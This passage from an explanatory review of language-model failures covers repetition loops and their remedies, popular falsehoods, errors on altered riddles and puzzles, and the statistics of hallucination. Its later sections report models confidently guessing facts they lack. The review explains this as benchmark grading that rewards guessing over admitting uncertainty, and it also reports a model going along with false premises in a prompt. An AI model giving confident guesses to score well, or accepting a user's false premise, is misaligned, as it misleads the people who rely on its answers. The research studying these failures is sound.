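Removing this habit completely may not be desirable. Continuing a pattern is often a useful skill, and fallback training has already shown the risk of teaching a model to set its context aside. It would be more useful for a model to rely on earlier text only as far as that text is correct. To do this, the model would have to recognise its own natural errors, which the models in these experiments missed most often.

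## Repetition and endless loops

A language model can also get stuck on text that contains no mistake. It repeats a sentence until the software stops the output at a length limit. In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same words exactly or almost exactly. In a reasoning loop, it tries an approach, finds that it fails, and tries the same approach again in different words.

Much repetition is useful. Songs have choruses, tables repeat a format on every line, and a proof may use one expression dozens of times. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) therefore counts a response as a loop only if it keeps returning to the same words and runs into the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, instead count a response as a loop if some 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive pieces of text) appears in it at least 20 times. When they loosened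 the threshold to ten appearances of a 10-gram, the rate for the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra responses they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the expression 33y/(2√14). Counting exact repeats also misses many loops in which a model repeats its reasoning in different words, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

### What prediction rewards

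Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, write 5,000 continuations of web pages. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of them ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Sampling each token at random from the model's probabilities reduced the rate to 0.22%.

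GPT-2's predictions contained about as much looping as human writing does, and training a model to predict text rewards it for matching that rate. The loops came from always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding), which people don't do. Holtzman and colleagues' perplexity figures correspond to an average loss of 2.52 nats per token on human text and 0.41 on the greedy text.

The temperature setting adjusts between these two ways of choosing. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software decodes greedily.

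Once a text has started to repeat itself, however, prediction does reward continuing. Suppose one document in a thousand repeats a single line to the end, and in all the others a line follows itself 1% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these predictions:

| Repetitions of the line so far | Chance that it comes again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, became more probable under a language model with each repetition. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in 11 instruction-tuned models with up to 200 copies of a sentence in the context. By the end, the typical odds in favour of the loop's next token ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to about 66 million to 1 in another.

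Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for continuing a loop, but not for starting loops more often than people do. With greedy decoding, a model that happens to repeat itself a few times keeps repeating, because each repetition raises the probability it assigns to the next one.

### Repetition in the training text

One explanation for why language models repeat themselves is that their training text is repetitive. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted five collections of text by how repetitive the passages were, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that had already occurred in it. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text.

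Li and colleagues then trained models on whole collections of text while randomly hiding repeated phrases from attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. These models repeated themselves much less. Because they changed the training and measured the result, this is strong evidence that repetition in the training text contributes to repetition in the output. But the models' output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text, so the text can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

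An earlier remedy, from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), changed the training objective by adding a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each token that had already appeared in the context, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The method reduced repeated four-word sequences by 97% when applied to the model's own continuations. The simpler version, which applies the penalty to ordinary training text, can also raise the probability of irrelevant tokens, according to *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022).

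### Copying circuits and the cross-model census

The other explanation concerns the trained network. Transformers contain attention heads, small units that each look up particular earlier tokens. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. In a loop, the same continuation follows every earlier copy, so the heads that keep names consistent also keep the loop going. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the rising confidence to these heads.

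Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, saw some attention heads lock onto the most recent stretch of text when a loop began. Smaller models got stuck earlier and more often. The researchers also blame the way some systems manage the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. To save memory, these systems discard tokens that receive little attention, so during a loop they keep the repeated text and discard the rest. A complete cache can't cause loops by itself, because it only saves the network from repeating calculations.

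The two explanations overlap, because networks learn to copy by training on repetitive text. Vera Zúñiga (September 2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites evidence that the amount of repetition in the training text determines whether induction heads form. The census tests whether a model's training text and size are enough to determine its behavior.

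Vera Zúñiga gave 17 published models two random tokens, then repeatedly added the model's most probable next token and dropped the oldest. Zúñiga ran this test from 96 starting pairs on each model and recorded how often it reached a fixed point, a token that the model repeats forever. Two of the transformer families tested, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters reached a fixed point from 43% of the starts, while the GPT-Neo model with 125 million did so from 5%. The difference held at every size tested, with Pythia between 37% and 80% and GPT-Neo never above 5%. Most models in both families tended to produce the same token, the line break, but Pythia models kept repeating it while GPT-Neo models went on to generate other tokens.

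On this measure, models of similar size trained on the same text can produce opposite results. The census can't identify the cause, because the two families differ in other ways, such as the details of their training. It also can't refute Li and colleagues, because Vera Zúñiga compared finished models and didn't change their training data. The closest substitute for such a change was a Pythia model trained on a version of The Pile with near-duplicates removed. It reached a fixed point from 43% of the starts, against 46% for the ordinary version. But the cleaned collection was smaller, so this model trained on almost half of it twice, which put some of the repetition back.

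The measure is also far from ordinary use, where a model's context is much longer than two tokens. In a companion study, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), four of six models had no fixed points left once the window grew to 16 tokens.

### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and had each model answer every problem 20 times at each temperature. Most of the models were products of distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on text written by a larger teacher. These are the rates at temperature 0:

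| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% suggests errors in learning. The effect of difficulty also suggests such errors, since the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

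In one response, this model kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both the teacher and the student continue from there at temperature 0.7. An idea that would advance the solution appeared in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations, but in only 1 of the student's.

### An easy step beside a hard one

Pipis and colleagues prove a proposition that explains how failing to learn a hard step can make a model repeat an easy one. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. Which step is correct depends on the problem. There are five equally common possibilities, and the student can't tell which of them fits. If it gives restating the probability q₀ and the five steps q₁ to q₅, its average loss is

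−0.3 ln q₀ − (0.7/5)(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln q₃ + ln q₄ + ln q₅).

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies, so the student should give restating a probability of q₀ = 0.3 and each of the five steps 0.7/5 = 0.14. Restating is then more than twice as probable as the correct step. Greedy decoding restates the fact, returns to the same decision and restates the fact again, although the teacher would have moved on. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

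In general, if the easy step has probability p and the student cannot distinguish between n hard steps, it gives each hard step a probability of (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.3, three hard steps are enough.

The student's choices at other temperatures follow from the same probabilities:

| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step | One of the four wrong steps |
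|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A higher temperature breaks the loop, but even at temperature 1 the student takes the correct step on only one attempt in seven, compared with seven in ten for the teacher.

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks through star-shaped graphs. In each graph, the starting point leads to a hub with five separate paths out, one of which ends at the goal. Each move in a training walk goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 or back to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the one at the hub, where the model has to work out which path ends at the goal.

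With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. On graphs with shorter paths, it learned the right choice and the loops disappeared. In a variant where the training walks sometimes went down a wrong path first, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

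The rising confidence also appeared in the graph experiments when Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training walks with ones that go back and forth between the start and the hub forever. Each time the model returned to the hub, it gave a higher probability to going back to the start, until that probability was close to 1. Without those walks, the probability stayed about the same or fell.

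Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another experiment, the training walks took one of the five paths at random, and the model learned to give each a probability of about 20%. Small differences between these probabilities persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same path and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At the higher temperatures tested, this rose to about 99%. Raising the temperature therefore works well only when the errors in learning are small.

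Real solutions are harder to analyse, because nobody can list all the steps a model might take next. But they do show that looping depends on the context as well as the model. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher model, QwQ-32B, continue a solution in which the student model had already repeated the same loop several times, QwQ-32B got stuck in that loop too.

### How the habit faded and came back

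Loops were common in early models such as GPT-2 and became rarer with instruction tuning. But supervised fine-tuning suppresses repetition only if its examples contain little of it. Li and colleagues found that 47.8% of the two-word sequences written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with short, varied answers, lowered the figure to 15.1%. Fine-tuning the base model instead on instructions built from Wikipedia articles, which are more repetitive, raised it to 54.1%.

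Looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Phi-4 rarely looped, while Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained on reasoning text from another model, looped in 43% of its responses at temperature 0. A version also trained with some reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared models from different stages of training on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. It distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

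| Model | Stage | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Base | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 16.9% | 24.6% |

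Numerical loops were common at every stage, so post-training did little to remove them. Some may not be faults, because many of the problems ask for long division and the decimals of a fraction eventually repeat. Statement loops were rare in the base models and became common only after reasoning training, so they don't look like a pretraining habit returning.

The text used for reasoning training is a more likely source, since it is full of restating, checking and starting over. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned three models to write long reviews of stories, once with the reviews alone and once with written-out reasoning before them. Models trained on the reviews alone nearly always finished. Those trained with the reasoning had 4,007 failures, 88.6% of which contained loops. Duan and colleagues found that in a statement loop, the content starts repeating before the wording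 does, often in a passage with many uses of "But" and "Wait".

By contrast, the mechanism that keeps a loop going has survived post-training. The 11 models in which Chen and Wang measured rising confidence were all instruction-tuned. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers repeated a word in the prompts of five aligned models and counted how many copies it took to keep each model from ending its answer. The same researchers observed that an endless repetition found in a base model carried over to models derived from it.

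This is weak evidence of masking, because the prompts were full of copies. Loops that start from an ordinary prompt are better evidence. Chen and Wang tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters at its developers' recommended settings. Changing only the requested format increased looping from 7% of responses when they asked for prose to 16% when they asked for formats such as lists, tables and computer-readable records.

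Reasoning models therefore seem to loop because of a tendency that post-training had masked and a new way of triggering it. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. Doing so would require running the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model on the same problems, and recording separately how often loops start and how long they last.

### Remedies and their side effects

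Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy. It removed most verbatim loops in the AIME experiments, but it is less effective against loops in which a model keeps returning to a line of reasoning it has already rejected. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of failed AIME solutions that contained such loops. Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling lowered that share from 83% to 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52% to 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model. More randomness also makes other mistakes more likely. On Chen and Wang's structured tasks, Llama 3.1 produced 66% of the requested items at the recommended settings and 47% when it sampled from its full distribution at temperature 1.

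Most software combines temperature with top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to exclude very unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. If the next token of a loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only candidate left, and the model can't leave the loop at that point. When Chen and Wang tested repeated passages with this threshold, 71% to 100% of them, depending on the model, ended up with only one candidate at every token, compared with none without top-p.

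A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has a fixed size, a loop can become strong enough to overcome it. Subtracting 3 from the logit raises the probability at which top-p locks a token from 0.9 to about 0.9945, or odds of about 180 to 1, but the models Chen and Wang measured went well above that. A penalty that grows with every repetition eventually becomes large enough to break the loop.

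A popular penalty called DRY grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, so it stays small in a loop of short lines. In all 199 loops that Chen and Wang observed with DRY on, these marks were at most seven tokens apart. DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. When users asked for something to be repeated word for word, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10% with DRY.

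Chen and Wang changed the DRY repetition penalty to depend on how many times a passage had occurred instead of how long it was. Only 1 of 1,800 structured responses then looped to the length limit, and accuracy in mathematics returned to normal. When models were asked to copy text, this version recovered only about half of the performance lost with DRY.

Penalties can also damage text that isn't looping. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a strong penalty to one of Google's Gemma 4 models and asked it for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code ran to the length limit with badly broken syntax. After using the command "writeln!" several times, the model switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist.

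Lazaridis and colleagues looked for a way to stop loops by changing a model's internal activity. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest Gemma 4 model got most of the first 47 right and then filled every remaining line with "Volans". Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed all 13 loops from 128 responses to the prompts they had used to choose the neuron. With new random seeds and partly new prompts, the same change reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, and three of those four had not occurred without the change.

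Edits tailored to each of the four models reduced the number of loops in 384 such responses from 46 to 12. The edits changed between two and about a thousand neurons or switched off three larger components. All the loops occurred on rewordings of prompts from the original search, and in one model, edits chosen at random worked about as well. Changing a few neurons can evidently start or stop a loop, but these results don't show that those neurons store the habit.

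Preference training aimed at the token where a loop begins worked better in one case. In Qwen3.5-4B, it cut looping responses from 181 to 0 out of 400. But 113 of the 181 that had looped still ran to the length limit without finishing, and a longer round of the same training left more than 20 looping responses and sharply lowered six of seven ability scores. Lazaridis and colleagues also tried the method on a Gemma 4 model, where it brought no net improvement.

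When allowed longer outputs, the two largest Gemma 4 models often switched from verbatim loops to endless self-correction. One generated thousands of tokens trying to find the title of a television episode, and even wrote "I am looping", without settling on an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that such a model lacks the fact it needs, so changing how it repeats itself can't fix the problem.

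## Saying what is likely instead of what is true

A model that lacks a fact may search for it endlessly, as one Gemma 4 model did with the title of a television episode. It may also write a plausible title and stop. Training on prediction rewards probable text, and the probable answer to a question isn't always the true one. The habit takes three forms:

- Repeating a popular falsehood means stating something untrue because many people write it. Lin and colleagues, who built the TruthfulQA benchmark, call such answers imitative falsehoods.
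- Giving a familiar answer to a changed question means recognising a well-known question, missing the detail that makes this one different, and giving the well-known answer.
- Guessing means stating something specific, such as a date or a reference, with no good basis for it. Most people who speak of a model's "hallucinations" have this in mind, though some researchers use the word for all three.

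### Popular falsehoods

In 2021 Lin and colleagues published 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Those models predate ChatGPT, and the questions have been public for five years, so a current model may have been trained on the answers. The results are better evidence of what pretraining rewards than of how today's assistants behave.

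Wen and colleagues tested truthfulness at many points during pretraining. Their prompt began with easy claims already labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judged a claim that was true but sounded implausible, or false but sounded plausible. One set had 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and another had 277 claims related to common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model could match the easy labels by judging either truth or plausibility, so only its answer to the last claim shows which of the two it was judging.

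Olmo 3 checkpoints switched repeatedly between saying what is likely and saying what is true throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues suggest that two kinds of internal mechanism share the network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one dominates. They tested the text's influence only on a number-pattern task, so its effect on truthfulness is a conjecture. But the switching shows that training on more text doesn't steadily make a base model more truthful.

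Post-training reduces this form of the habit. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training made models repeat fewer misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is less clear whether the correction holds when nobody asks for the truth.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested the post-trained version of Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, on 25 facts. They put a falsehood about each fact in the prompt in five ways. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for only one to four of the facts. When they took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in a question about the weather in "Sydney, the capital of Australia", the model accepted it for 18.

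In 25 cases where the model went along with a falsehood, Davide and Collovà could still read the right answer from its later layers. When they removed the activation direction for the false word, the model gave the right answer in 11 of the 25. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, never corrected the answer. Removing the direction used by a probe that told true from false with 77% accuracy didn't correct it either, which is another case of a probe reading information that doesn't control the answer.

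These falsehoods came from the prompt, so the experiment partly measures whether the model accepts a user's premise, and it covers only one small model. Still, it shows that testing a model by asking outright for the truth can make it look more reliable than it is. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning suppresses popular falsehoods under some wordings of a question rather than removing them.

### Riddles without a trick

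In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that the horse is named Sunday. If the cowboy rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs and asked nine models each question ten times. They report that no model used a thinking mode. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the look-alikes. They used inventive reasoning, such as wordplay or some other non-literal reading, on 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles. They still used it on 49.7% of trials with look-alikes, which have no trick, and it accounted for 90.8% of their errors there.

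| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Look-alikes correct | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
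| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked for the rest. The more accurately a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. General reasoning skill would have helped with both, so this is good evidence that the errors come from recall.

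Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the riddles as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had and still answered most of the look-alikes correctly, so a model can memorize a riddle without repeating its answer when the question changes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since, and these may do better, given the rise from 47% to 86% between the two Gemini versions.

A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% correct on the riddles and 80.5% on the look-alikes. The comparison slightly favors the people, because each of them answered three questions of each kind in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models received each question separately. It is also reasonable to suspect a trick when a question has such an obvious answer. The scoring allowed for that by accepting any inventive answer that held up, such as that a horse named Sunday left on a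 Monday.

Training a model to predict text encourages this habit less directly than it encourages repeating popular falsehoods. Text that opens like the cowboy riddle nearly always ends with the name of the horse, so recalling that ending lowers the loss on ordinary text. A perfect predictor would also account for the one word that differs in the changed version. A model that misses this word is predicting imperfectly, but the error adds little to the training loss because changed versions are so rare.

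### One altered puzzle, worked through

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as little of the text as they could. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

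Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons end up one colour, the other two counts are both 0, so the difference between them is 0 and must have been a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Its answer is yes, because every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after those 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

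OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also answered yes, but with an argument carried over from the original puzzle. It found a quantity that no meeting changes, showed that an all-maroon ending was the only one consistent with it, and concluded that this ending was possible. The argument is incomplete because it doesn't show how a series of meetings could produce that ending. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of them, o1 reached a wrong answer by following the original solution almost exactly.

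To see whether models could do the easy reasoning at all, the researchers reworded 64 of the altered puzzles and kept the logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever two rivals meet. These are the scores of five of the nine models on those 64 puzzles:

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
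| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher after the rewording. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording must have lowered their scores. But seven of the nine still did worse on the reworded easy puzzles than on the hard originals, so the wording isn't the whole explanation. Evidently, either they found some of the easy reasoning difficult or they had memorized the originals' answers.

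*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to this error, in which a model confidently reproduces a remembered solution that no longer fits. The study tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 new variants of them. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Prompts that called for structured reasoning helped but didn't close the gap.

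### The same error in everyday questions

Suppose someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to get there too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and introduces 500 questions with similar traps. The Gemini model tested got 3.6% of them wrong, the GPT model 8.8%, the Claude model 16.2% and the DeepSeek model 36.4%. Every question contains a trap, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

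In a second test, models had to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. Error rates across eight model configurations ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these errors, the model failed to apply facts that it could state correctly when asked about them separately.

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem in which the model gives the answer with the more common associations. But they assume that, once a prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't move the model towards either one, which comes close to assuming the result. So the theorem describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive detail, but the evidence that models sometimes ignore it comes from the experiments.

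### Sensitivity to output probability

Models also do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this sensitivity to output probability. They had GPT-4 decode messages in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

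Bayes' rule explains why a good predictor would behave this way. Suppose a model's reading of the coded letters favours the right message over a wrong one by 50 to 1. If both messages are equally common in text, the model should prefer the right one. If the wrong one is 1,000 times as common, the model should prefer it by 20 to 1. Taking account of how common each message is makes sense when reading smudged handwriting. In a cipher, the letters determine the message completely, but that only helps a model that can decode them reliably.

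How common the task is also matters. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a popular choice on the web. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, GPT-4 produced a fluent but incorrect sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

If unreliable decoding is the cause, working step by step should help, and it does, up to a point. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on an early version of o1, reports large gains on rare versions of common tasks. But cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. The model also tended to write more reasoning before it reached an improbable answer. Differences between common and rare tasks returned when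 the tasks got harder, for example when o1 had to sort words that all begin with the letter i.

Newer models still have related problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that performance differs markedly between textbook probability exercises and exercises whose obvious answer is wrong, and that some errors depend on how the question is worded.

None of these studies compares an assistant with its own base model, so they can't show how much of the habit post-training removed. Much of it remained in 2026, when nine assistants got about half of the trick-free riddles wrong. Reasoning training reduces the habit, judging by o3's scores on the altered puzzles, but o1's cipher results show that the underlying preference for likely text can survive that training.

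### Why a good predictor invents facts

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation of such guesses has six steps:

1. Training on prediction makes a base model's probabilities match how often things occur in text.
2. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by having read them.
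3. However large the training text is, new text will mention some facts of this kind that it left out.
4. A base model that writes the way people do will therefore state some of these facts, and get them wrong.
5. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer the same zero as a wrong one.
6. Developers want high benchmark scores, so the guessing survives.

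To prove the part about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misclassified) − V/E − δ.

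The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above 1/E and how often those statements occur in the text. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if the two differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

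A model that has never read a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is right, so the misclassified share is close to one half. V/E is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. Together, these mean that nearly every date the model states must be wrong.

Facts that appear exactly once in the training text help estimate how often such cases come up. Suppose we remove one randomly chosen mention of a birthday from that text. If it was the only mention of that person's birthday, the text no longer contains the fact. The share of birthday mentions that are the only one for that person therefore estimates how often a new document will need a birthday that the training text never gave. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. The facts seen once are used only to estimate this frequency, and a model could remember all of them and still make the predicted number of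 errors on facts it never saw.

The earlier minimum of 20% errors on birthdays comes from this. The exact theorem subtracts δ and two corrections, 2/E and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the corrections lower the 20% to about 18%. With 10,000 examples, they exceed 20%, so the theorem sets no minimum. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

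### What a guess is worth

The argument about grading needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k at t/(1 − t). Here is what a model with 30% confidence can expect:

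| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence at which answering pays | Expected score of a guess at 30% | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

If a benchmark gives no credit for admitting uncertainty and no penalty for wrong answers, a model with any confidence above zero in an answer should expect to score higher by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose penalizing wrong answers on the benchmarks that developers already care about, and stating in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

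In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They report that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0, it averages −0.51 points per question and the newer model averages −0.04. Any penalty above about 0.04 points for a wrong answer puts the newer model first. Even so, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong.

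### Objections to the statistical account

Some researchers attribute the problem to the architecture. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that transformers produce coherent text with no mechanism for tying their claims to evidence, and that better incentives therefore can't solve the problem. The paper relies on a 2024 proof that no computable model can agree with every computable truth. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof concerns a model that must match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never states a falsehood. Such a program would predict text very poorly, which is why they consider errors inevitable only for base models.

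The theory is also limited by what it counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version treats errors as a separate category but assumes that the training text contains none. It can therefore give a minimum rate of error, but it doesn't explain popular falsehoods, which models learn from errors in that text. Missing knowledge also doesn't explain the mistakes about scientists, because the models had the facts.

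The weakest step in the argument is the one from benchmarks to training. Grading may well encourage guessing, but it doesn't compel developers to train for it, because they choose the rewards that change a model's parameters. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It also released a model that declines half the questions in SimpleQA, while most benchmarks still gave no credit for declining.

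### Calibration before and after post-training

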